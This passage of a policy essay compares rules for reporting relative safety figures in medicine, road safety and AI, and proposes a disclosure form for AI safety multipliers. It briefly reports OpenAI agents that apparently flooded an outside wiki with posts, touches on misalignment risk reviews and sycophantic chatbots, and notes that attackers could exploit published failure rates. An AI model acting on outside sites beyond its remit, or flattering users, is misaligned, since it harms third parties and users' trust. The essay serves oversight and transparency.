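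Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* tries to judge total risk without such a number. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings combines separate claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that existing measures would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. The argument uses some relative evidence, since one of the claims relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models. But its conclusion is about how much risk there is, not whether risk has fallen since the last model.

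*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that Anthropic's estimate of this risk rose from "very low" to "low". The risk can rise even if newer models misbehave less often in a given test, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and people may give it more work and more freedom.

METR, the independent evaluator, reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review can test whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but not whether the evidence is complete. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text but did neither, and the changes METR made after Anthropic's feedback did not alter METR's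 conclusions.

METR had extensive non-public data for a second part of the report, on the risk from AI that automates research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. It also said those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are consistent because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low.

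These reviews address the question that a multiplier leaves open, but words such as "low" are hard to check. Readers can't tell whether a "low" risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000 a year, the way they can tell that 0.67 crashes per million miles is below 3.77. Two reviewers who agree on the word may also have different probabilities in mind.

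## Reporting rules in medicine, road safety and AI

The vendor of the hypothetical office agent can truthfully call its new version "13.4 times safer", even though irreversible failures have doubled. Industries differ in what they require a company to report alongside such a figure. Drug companies face the strictest rules. Most AI standards are voluntary and cover only part of the field, although some laws prohibit misleading claims.

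### Trial reports

Medical journals use CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised trials. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) lists 30 items that a report should include at minimum. The checklist has no legal force, but journals can require it. For an outcome that either happens or doesn't, reports should give "both absolute and relative effect size", with a confidence interval for each (item 26).

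The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) explains that neither the relative nor the absolute figure is complete alone. In one of its model examples, 31.9% of newborns died or still needed oxygen at their expected date of delivery after early treatment, compared with 38.2% after delayed treatment. The relative risk was 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) and the absolute difference was 6.3 percentage points (2.7 to 9.9).

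When an outcome is common, a ratio close to 1 can hide a serious harm. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the previous CONSORT guideline, gives an example comparing two kinds of drug that reduce stomach acid. Of the patients on one kind, 18.3% died in hospital, compared with 17.5% on the other, a relative risk of 1.05. The estimated difference was 0.93 percentage points, or almost one extra death per 100 patients, though its confidence interval just includes zero.

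A vendor that followed CONSORT would also have to report the irreversible failures. Under CONSORT, researchers should report results for every planned outcome, including each component of a composite, and all harms in each group. Researchers who grade harms by severity should say who graded them and whether the graders knew which treatment each patient had received. CONSORT uses the word "harms" rather than "safety" because it better reflects a treatment's negative effects.

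CONSORT advises trial reports to give both absolute and relative effects, but reviews since its publication found that only 8% to 20% do, according to the *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*. The lowest figure matches that in *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data*, a 2020 review in which 8% of reports gave both effects with confidence intervals. That review suggests that journals should either enforce the rule or relax it, since the event rates in each group plus one measure of effect can convey the full picture.

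The 8% makes practice look worse than it is, because a report that prints both event rates and a relative risk fails the test even though readers can calculate the absolute difference themselves. Reporting of harms is also poor. CONSORT's explanation cites a review of 184 drug trials from leading journals, 28% of which did not say how researchers collected data on harms. None of these figures compares reports from before and after CONSORT, so they show low compliance but do not show that CONSORT had no effect.

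### Drug advertising

American law requires drug advertising to be truthful and not misleading, to balance benefits with risks, and to reveal material facts. *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023), nonbinding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends that companies give results for the control group as well as the treated group. If they use a relative figure, they should place the absolute one "prominently and in direct conjunction" with it. In the FDA's example, an advertisement that says a drug cuts the risk of stroke by 50% should add that 1% of treated patients had a stroke, compared with 2% of the control group.

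The FDA also advises companies not to play down a serious risk by stressing how improbable it is. The office agent's vendor would do this if it reported 20 irreversible failures in a million tasks as "only 0.002% of tasks", even though the figure is accurate. But whether a company follows this advice doesn't settle whether a particular claim is misleading or breaks the law.

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI, 2024) states in a note to clause 6.1 of its code that relative risk "should never be referred to without also referring to the absolute risk". Companies may give the absolute risk by itself. The code also bans "hanging comparisons", which call a medicine better without naming what it is better than, and unqualified use of the word "safe". Under these rules, "13.4 times safer" would need a named comparator and both failure rates.

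This code isn't law, but McDermott Will & Emery's *ABPI Code 2024 & the PMCPA Constitution and Procedure* explains that members of the association have to follow it and that most other companies agree to. In Canada, general guidance from the advertising reviewer PAAB is that absolute results should appear in type at least 75% as large as the relative claim.

The PMCPA, which administers the British code, has ruled against companies under this rule. In *CASE AUTH/3760/4/23*, a member of the public complained about a press release on the website of the drug company GSK. The PMCPA ruled that GSK had made a misleading claim, but found no breach of the duty to maintain high standards. The complainant said that the PMCPA had already upheld complaints about two other companies, whose press releases gave only the relative efficacy of their COVID-19 vaccines.

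The complainant later found similar GSK press releases still online. The PMCPA first made its most serious finding, that GSK had brought discredit on the industry, but GSK got it overturned (Fierce Pharma, *GSK overturns UK watchdog's most serious sanction in COVID press release row*).

Because the rule prohibits a specific omission, a member of the public could spot a breach without being a statistician. But PMCPA's *Clause 7* shows that the 2014 code already contained almost the same wording, so these companies left out the absolute reduction even though the rule had been clear for years. Including it wouldn't necessarily have made the vaccine press releases clear, because the absolute reduction in a vaccine trial also depends on how long the trial lasts.

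The office agent's vendor could meet the requirement on relative risk by also stating its two overall failure rates, without mentioning irreversible actions. The main text of clause 6.1 might prohibit this omission, since it forbids misleading by "undue emphasis" and requires enough information for readers to form their own opinion.

### Crashes per mile and miles per crash

In the United States, the federal reporting order for automated vehicles requires companies to report crashes but not the miles they drove, so the public can't calculate crash rates from these reports alone. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats such reports as a way to notice safety problems and considers studies that also count miles stronger evidence for comparisons. Those studies still depend on a suitable benchmark and matching driving conditions.

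Specialists from universities, insurers and the industry, including Waymo and Cruise, wrote a checklist for these studies. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes 15 recommendations, divided into smaller items. It labels many of these items "required", but no company has to follow them.

One recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash, because equal gains in miles per crash can prevent very different numbers of crashes:

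| | Benchmark, miles per crash | Automated car, miles per crash | Gain in miles | Crashes avoided per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First car | 750,000 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Second car | 250,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 | 2 | 50% |

The second car avoids six times as many crashes for the same gain in miles per crash. We predict the number of crashes by multiplying distance by crashes per mile, so equal reductions in that rate prevent equal numbers of crashes. With miles per crash, we divide instead, so each additional 250,000 miles per crash prevents fewer crashes than the last.

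Crashes per mile are also easier to combine than miles per crash. A car with 5 minor and 10 serious crashes per million miles has 15 in total. The same car drives 200,000 miles per minor crash and 100,000 per serious one, but few readers would see at a glance that this means about 67,000 miles per crash overall.

The choice of unit changes how large the absolute gain looks but not the safety multiplier, which is 1.33 for the first car and 2 for the second. Scanlon and colleagues recommend this format but don't require it.

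The checklist is stricter about severity. Researchers who use minor crashes to draw conclusions about severe ones must discuss the limits of doing so, because an 80% reduction in minor crashes doesn't imply the same reduction in severe ones. They must also match the units of the two crash rates and address differences in how each side reports crashes. Correcting for differences in exposure, such as where and when the cars drive, is only "recommended". A study could therefore satisfy every required item with a poorly matched benchmark, as long as the researchers disclosed the problem.

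Waymo says it designed its research to comply with the checklist, and that work is under way to turn the checklist into an international standard. Its safety page shows the number of crashes avoided next to each headline percentage, and gives rates and 95% confidence intervals further down. But the intervals leave out uncertainty about the large correction for unreported human crashes, which Waymo says is hard to calculate. The checklist permits this omission because it lets researchers discuss a major source of uncertainty instead of including it in the calculation.

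### Standards for AI evaluations

The most detailed reporting checklist for AI developers, proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), covers only benchmarks of what models can do with chemistry and biology that might help someone make a weapon. Developers following it would report the number of test items, an example item, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

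The precision of Astra's 2.9 multiplier on the hallucination benchmark in OpenAI's announcement depends heavily on the number of items. If the benchmark had 500 items and we treat the two models' results as independent, the 95% interval would run from about 1.8 to 4.7. With 5,000 items, it would run from 2.5 to 3.4. STREAM as written wouldn't apply to this benchmark, though McCaslin and colleagues say it would be fairly easy to extend to other fields.

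STREAM also asks developers to compare the model with people and describe those people, or to explain why they used a different comparison. Some reports have described a model as "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. In ordinary capability tests, companies have also compared their models' scores with outdated scores for competitors' models. If publishing a detail would help someone misuse the model, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the detail to an independent body and publish that body's statement instead.

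The standard measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was. There is no good evidence yet that it has changed practice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with the standard, but those reports were published before it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published two non-binding documents on AI benchmarks in early 2026. One is draft guidance on running automated tests of language models and reporting the results. The other covers statistics and distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider population is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions, but it is the measure a company needs if it plans to use a model on its own questions.

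Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk and to send the EU's AI Office a report with their evidence, assumptions and reasons for releasing the model. The report includes the evidence behind any claim that a model is "similarly safe or safer". The estimates don't have to be numerical, however. The public may also see only a summary, so a regulator could have the information needed to judge a multiplier when customers don't.

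A ratio based on incidents also depends on whether the developer discloses them. On 5 September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour within weeks. To support comparisons between models, the framework would need to cover how much each model is used as well as the incidents.

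Few standards ask how many failures to expect in use. Yu and colleagues suggest a simple estimate:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

In one published example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. But self-harm made up only 0.05% of requests in WildChat, a public collection of chats, while sexual content made up 5.93%. Multiplying each failure rate by the topic's share of requests gives about 1 self-harm failure and 900 sexual content failures per 100,000 total requests. The published table has a much lower figure for sexual content, apparently because it swaps two results. The estimate assumes that real requests are as hard to handle as the test prompts, which is often untrue.

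### Laws against misleading claims

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models or about how the developers manage that risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar rule.

Because the California law covers "misleading" statements, a developer could break it by reporting a true ratio. For example, a developer could announce that its safeguards make help with biological weapons "ten times rarer" but leave out that the most dangerous kind of help had become more common. However, the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so the developer might argue that it only reported its test result. The law also covers only catastrophes, such as an event that kills or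 seriously injures more than 50 people, so it wouldn't apply to the office agent's deleted records.

Consumer law is much broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against claims that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. A company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it.

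A literally true claim can fail this test. In the 1980s, Kraft advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk. That was true, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium, and the FTC found that the advertisements implied the slices had as much calcium as the milk. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1992. By the same reasoning, "13.4 times safer" would be deceptive if managers reasonably took it to mean that the agent had become safer at the tasks they worry about most, because the vendor has evidence only for the 13.4 figure.

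In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over accuracy figures for its AI software, which summarises patients' records for hospitals. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, and the attorney general's investigation concluded that its figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculates them. By the rule of three, a company would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations to support that rate with 95% confidence.

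The FTC took action in 2025 against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool had been developed for academic writing and was 53% accurate in tests on general writing. The advertised figure was therefore based on the wrong pool of text for most customers. Both regulators objected to figures they considered inaccurate or unsupported, so neither case shows how they would treat a correct multiplier with a misleading implication.

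The table shows whether each set of rules covers the information a reader needs to interpret a multiplier. "Partly" means the rules cover the item only in some cases or in general terms.

| Rules | Baseline | Absolute rate | Uncertainty | Breakdown by class | Severity | Expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025 (journal standard) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| FDA guidance (advice) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
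| ABPI code (industry rule) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| RAVE (advice) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| STREAM (advice, chemistry and biology only) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| EU Code (voluntary, systemic risks only) | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| SB 53, RAISE and consumer law (binding) | General bar on misleading claims | General bar | General bar | General bar | General bar | General bar |

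## A reporting standard for AI safety multipliers

None of these rules requires a company to publish everything a customer needs to interpret a multiplier. But most parts of such a disclosure exist, and the whole disclosure fits on one page that a developer could attach to any multiplier it publishes.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) provides the closest precedent, a template for red-team tests, in which people or programs try to make an AI model misbehave. The template's 22 fields include the exact number of failures, the number and unit of trials, an upper bound on the failure rate and the strongest claim the result supports. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for evaluation reports, adds the baseline and the decision criteria the developer set in advance.

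### The form

In the last column, "new" means that an item has no precedent in the standards described so far and follows from the arithmetic of multipliers.

| Item | What the developer enters | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Event | What counts as a failure | CONSORT; Kaur |
| 2. Counts and exposure | Failures and amount of use for both systems, in the same unit | RAVE; Kaur |
| 3. Baseline | The comparison system, plus the multiplier against one credible alternative | *Evaluation Cards* for the baseline; the alternative is new |
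| 4. Absolute rates | Both failure rates, with 95% intervals | CONSORT |
| 5. Harm classes | The same figures for each class, worst class first | Abbas and colleagues for the classes; the order is new |
| 6. Harm ratio | The ratio over a stated range of costs, and the cost at which it crosses 1 | New, though Abbas and colleagues vary a similar exchange rate |
| 7. Severe classes with no failures | An upper bound on the rate | Kaur; Yu and colleagues |
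| 8. Task mix | The share of each kind of task in the test and in expected use | Partly Kaur |
| 9. Expected incidents | Failures in each class at the planned volume of use | New; Yu and colleagues stop at a rate per request |
| 10. Decision | What the figures support, under criteria set in advance | Kaur; *Evaluation Cards* |
| 11. Check date | When somebody will compare the forecast with actual failures | New |

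A developer that lacks a figure should keep the row and enter "not measured". Judging by OpenAI's announcement, that would be the entry in most rows for the claim that Astra is "three times less likely" to misstate its capabilities. Such gaps are common. In nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact numbers of both failures and trials.

Exact counts can still mislead if their units differ. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which the model gave a harmful answer in four cases out of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. But Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt. If a prompt counted as a failure whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, the share of harmful answers could range from 0.24% to 1.2%. Two developers' reported rates could therefore differ by a factor of five just because one counts prompts and the other counts answers.

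Near-duplicate test items also make the exposure in the second row look larger than it is. For example, 1,000 prompts written in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, contain about as much information as 526 independent prompts, according to a standard formula that Kaur includes.

The third row is for a second baseline because the developer chooses the first. Waymo would report 3.8, its approximate multiplier without the correction for unreported crashes, next to 5.6. OpenAI would report 2.4 for customers who already use AutoReview next to 9.2 for those who don't.

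### The form for the office agent

For the office agent, the credible alternative is the company's current practice, in which a person approves the old version's irreversible actions. Suppose this person catches 90% of the mistakes. Suppose also that the vendor looked for one more severe kind of failure, leaks of customer data, and found none.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Event | A task done wrongly, before any human check |
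| 2. Counts and exposure | Old version: 19,000 failures in 1,000,000 tasks. New version: 1,415 in 1,000,000. One month each |
| 3. Baseline | Old version: multiplier 13.4 (12.7 to 14.2). Old version with human approval, against the new version without it: 13.4 overall, 0.05 for irreversible actions |
| 4. Absolute rates | 1.90% (1.87% to 1.93%) and 0.14% (0.13% to 0.15%) |
| 5. Irreversible actions | 10 and 20 failures in 1,000. Relative risk 2.0 (0.9 to 4.8) |
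| Account changes | 990 and 495 failures in 99,000. Relative risk 0.50 (0.45 to 0.56) |
| Drafting | 18,000 and 900 failures in 900,000. Relative risk 0.050 (0.047 to 0.053) |
| 6. Harm ratio | 0.40 if an irreversible failure costs $5,000, 1.49 at $200,000, 1.87 at $1,000,000. Crosses 1 at $58,950 |
| 7. Severe class with no failures | Data leaks: none in 99,000 account changes, so below 1 in 33,000 |
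| 8. Task mix | The same in the test and in planned use: 90% drafting, 9.9% account changes, 0.1% irreversible actions |
| 9. Expected incidents | Each month: 20 irreversible failures (9 to 35), 495 mistaken account changes, 900 bad drafts, up to 3 data leaks |
| 10. Decision | Use the new version for drafting and account changes. For irreversible actions, keep human approval and test further |
| 11. Check date | After two months |

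The interval for irreversible actions comes from an exact method. A common approximation gives an upper end of 4.3 instead of 4.8, which does not change the decision. The new version could have anywhere from slightly fewer irreversible failures than the old one to almost five times as many. Its safety on these actions is therefore unproven, and it may well have become worse.

A vendor could truthfully write instead that irreversible failures showed "no statistically significant change", but this would be uninformative, because a test with 1,000 actions per version has only about a 45% chance of detecting a doubling of the failure rate from 1% to 2%. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 2,300 actions per version. Smaller changes require larger samples. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 4,670 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%.

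The company could run such a test on a copy of its records, where any damage could be undone. It could also wait for the check date. If both versions kept their present rates for two months, producing 20 failures against 40, the interval would run from 1.1 to 3.6 and the deterioration would be fairly clear.

The second baseline matters most for the decision. Today's arrangement lets one irreversible mistake a month through, and its expected harm is $1,055,000 a month at the usual costs. The company has three main options:

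| Option | Irreversible mistakes that get through | Monthly loss | Harm ratio against today |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version for everything, no approval | 20 | $4,265,500 | 4.0 |
| New version for everything, approval kept | 2 | $665,500 | 0.63 |
| New version for drafting and account changes, old version with approval for the rest | 1 | $465,500 | 0.44 |

Counting the approver's pay of $30,000 a month barely changes these ratios. But the second option is better than today's arrangement only if the approver catches more than about 71% of mistakes, and Abbas and colleagues point out that human reviewers tend to rely too much on automated suggestions. The third option is better however many mistakes the approver catches. It also fits their advice to separate writing text from authorising actions in systems that act on customers' behalf, and to verify an action before the system carries it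 out.

The rule of three gives the upper bound on data leaks. If one leak would cost $1,000,000, a bound of three a month allows for up to $3,000,000 of unobserved harm each month.

### A model headline

Most people will read only one sentence about a new system. For the office agent it could be:

*In one month's work, the new version failed at 0.14% of tasks, compared with 1.9% for the old version, but at 2% of irreversible actions, compared with 1%, so a person should keep approving those.*

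The sentence gives the overall rates, then the worst class, then the decision. The vendor can add "13.4 times fewer failures" after it.

The same pattern works for Waymo. Over 271.3 million driverless miles on city streets, its cars had about 182 injury crashes, compared with an estimated 1,023 for human drivers in the same areas. They had 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with an estimated 58. These figures are about as impressive as "82% fewer" and "95% fewer", but they also include the counts and the kind of road.

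### Evidence from drug facts boxes

Medicine has tested a similar one-page summary. *The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) describes a table that lists how many people had each outcome with and without a drug, based on the trials the FDA reviewed. Its example is Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors add to antidepressants. The share of patients who had a clinically important improvement was 11 percentage points higher with Abilify than with a placebo, and the share who developed severe restlessness was 21 points higher. Journal articles on the same trials had described the drug as "well tolerated".

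In one trial, 231 Americans saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs. Of those who also saw drug facts boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the standard advertisements. Wiencke, in *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*, reports a second trial, with drugs for heart disease. With the box, 72% of people correctly identified how much one drug reduced the risk of a heart attack. Without it, 9% did, and 65% overestimated the benefit at least tenfold.

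The standard advertisements contained no figures on how well the drugs worked, so these trials mainly test the effect of providing the numbers. *Risk communication in tables versus text* (Brick, McDowell and Freeman, 2020) isolated the effect of layout by giving 2,305 people in the UK the same figures in either a table or prose. Table readers answered 79.6% of questions correctly and prose readers 69.7%, and the benefit appeared at every level of education and skill with numbers. Six weeks later, the groups remembered almost equally little (29.8% and 27.7%), and the layout made no difference to which treatment people would recommend.

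This suggests that most of the benefit would come from AI developers publishing figures they now leave out, and a smaller part from presenting those figures in a table.

The evidence is encouraging but not strong. The box's inventors, Schwartz and Woloshin, owned shares in Informulary, a company they had founded. Brick and colleagues noted that every earlier experiment favoured the box and suspected that researchers had left less favourable results unpublished. According to *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, the panel behind a German guideline on health information could include only two small trials, both positive, and made no clear recommendation.

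*Impact Assessment Card* (2025), a design for summarising AI uses, cites evidence that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%". But in a trial of 2,944 people, Schwartz and Woloshin found that percentages alone worked at least as well as percentages with frequencies. Some of Brick and colleagues' participants took "out of 100" to mean that the researchers had studied only 100 people. Printing the percentage beside the actual count, such as "2% (20 failures in 1,000 actions)", avoids that misunderstanding.

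In another trial of the same size, some participants read a short explanation that a drug can improve a laboratory measure without making patients healthier. Of these, 71% chose a drug that prevented heart attacks over one that only lowered cholesterol, compared with 59% of those who had not read it. A benchmark is likewise a stand-in for failures in use, so it may be worth including a sentence on what the test cannot show.

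Congress asked the FDA to consider requiring such a box, and the agency decided against it. In its final report, *Implementation of Section 3507 of the Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, the FDA explained that one format could not cover every drug. Some drugs have several uses, conflicting trials or complicated doses, and a box based on one trial might give a skewed picture. The FDA accepted that the format could work for a drug with a single use and simple data.

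A general-purpose AI model has far more uses than any drug, so a single form for "GPT-6 Astra" would run into the same difficulty. The form better suits one system in one use, such as the office agent at one company. A developer that publishes a multiplier for a whole model could fill in the form for the test that produced the multiplier, and let its customers fill in the task mix and expected incidents.

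### Rules for public bodies

Public bodies need the same entries whether they are comparing companies, setting thresholds, granting exemptions or repeating developers' figures. They can require developers to report these entries.

An agency that compares two companies should ask both for multipliers that use the same event, baseline and task mix. As Waymo's figures for single cities showed, a robotaxi company could have the higher multiplier just because it operates where people crash more often. The agency has to compare the companies where they both operate, or adjust both companies' figures to the same set of streets.

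A dangerous system can pass a threshold stated only as a ratio while a much safer one fails, so a regulator should also limit the absolute rate and require that no harm class get worse by more than a set margin. For uplift trials, it should check that the control group's success rate is low enough for the threshold to be reachable.

The EU code exempts "similarly safe or safer" models from outside evaluation. Exemptions like this should depend on the unfavourable end of the interval for each class of action, rather than on the point estimate. The office agent would qualify for drafting and account changes, but not for irreversible actions, where its relative risk could be as high as 4.8. The exemption should lapse on the check date unless the actual failures match the forecast.

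An agency that quotes a multiplier lends it authority, so it should print both rates, say who measured them, and pass on the doubts it knows about. Drug companies draft the official labels for their own products, and the FDA approves them. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* (Wang, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labels of new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that the FDA's own reviewers considered important to the approval. The FDA had published the rest, but in documents that can run to hundreds of pages.

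### Objections

Small developers may struggle to complete the form, mainly because of the rare classes. Rows 1 to 4 take almost no extra work, since anyone who calculates a multiplier already has counts for both systems. Kaur makes the same point about the red-team template, although some of its fields need extra work, such as testing the method on a model known to be dangerous. For the rare classes, a small company may not have 2,300 irreversible actions per version to test, while a large one can draw on its own traffic. The small company can enter "not measured" or avoid publishing a multiplier, but either choice puts it at a disadvantage against a larger competitor.

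Companies also want to keep some information secret, particularly how much customers use their products. They can state expected incidents per million tasks and let each customer multiply by its own volume. They can also keep the test items private so that nobody trains a model on them, but then outsiders can't check the result. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model "refuses 94% of harmful prompts" and lists the prompts, the instructions to the raters and the reason for the threshold as details that developers typically withhold. So a developer could fill in all eleven rows and still make a claim that outsiders can't reproduce.

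The severity classes and costs are open to manipulation, as the merging of account changes with irreversible actions showed. Fixing both before the test, letting outsiders help set the costs, and giving irreversible failures their own row all make this harder. Abbas and colleagues also want limits on severe failures to hold for each affected group, since an average can hide a much higher rate in one of them. Someone still has to decide how to classify failures. When an expert committee discussed the drug box, one member asked how anyone would decide what goes in it, and the form for AI provides no general rule either.

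Many readers will ignore the detail, and those who read it may not act on it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed warnings that a chatbot flatters its users changed how people saw the chatbot but did not reliably make them less susceptible to its advice. The FDA tested advertisements for a fictional cholesterol drug on about 4,800 people. Among those shown print advertisements, 42% of people who saw both a frequency and a percentage could say how many patients the drug would help, compared with 3% of those who saw no figures. But the figures did not change people's attitudes to the drug or their intentions to take it. Some interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI models, thought that a label could not cover the complexities at all.

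These studies mostly concern consumers, but the form is for the person who approves a deployment. That person would have to sign a decision in row 10, directly below the expected number of irreversible failures. Other readers can rely on the headline. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) similarly proposes an AI "nutrition label" that non-experts can read, with a link to the underlying data. But no experiment has tested whether managers decide better with such a form. In the experiment suggested earlier, where groups of managers see different versions of the office agent's figures, one group could see the completed form.

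Absolute figures can also alarm or falsely reassure people. "Twenty irreversible failures a month" sounds worse than "0.002% of tasks", though both describe the same agent. The form reduces this problem by reporting failures as a share of the tasks in their own class, here 2%, beside the baseline's 1%. It can't stop one figure from influencing how people judge another. In the FDA's experiment, people generally thought a more effective drug was less risky, even though the risks were identical. A manager impressed by the improvement in drafting may likewise underrate the danger in the row for irreversible actions, which is one reason to print the worst class first.

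Finally, a table of weaknesses could help attackers. If a safeguard fails on 0.5% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who reads the table knows to expect a success after about 200 tries. Most attackers could discover this by trying, and failure rates for broad classes of request reveal much less than example prompts. For requests for help with weapons or serious cyberattacks, the developer could give the full form to a regulator or an independent body and publish only that body's statement, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest for chemistry and biology tests. The public would then have to trust that body on the classes where a mistake would do the most harm.
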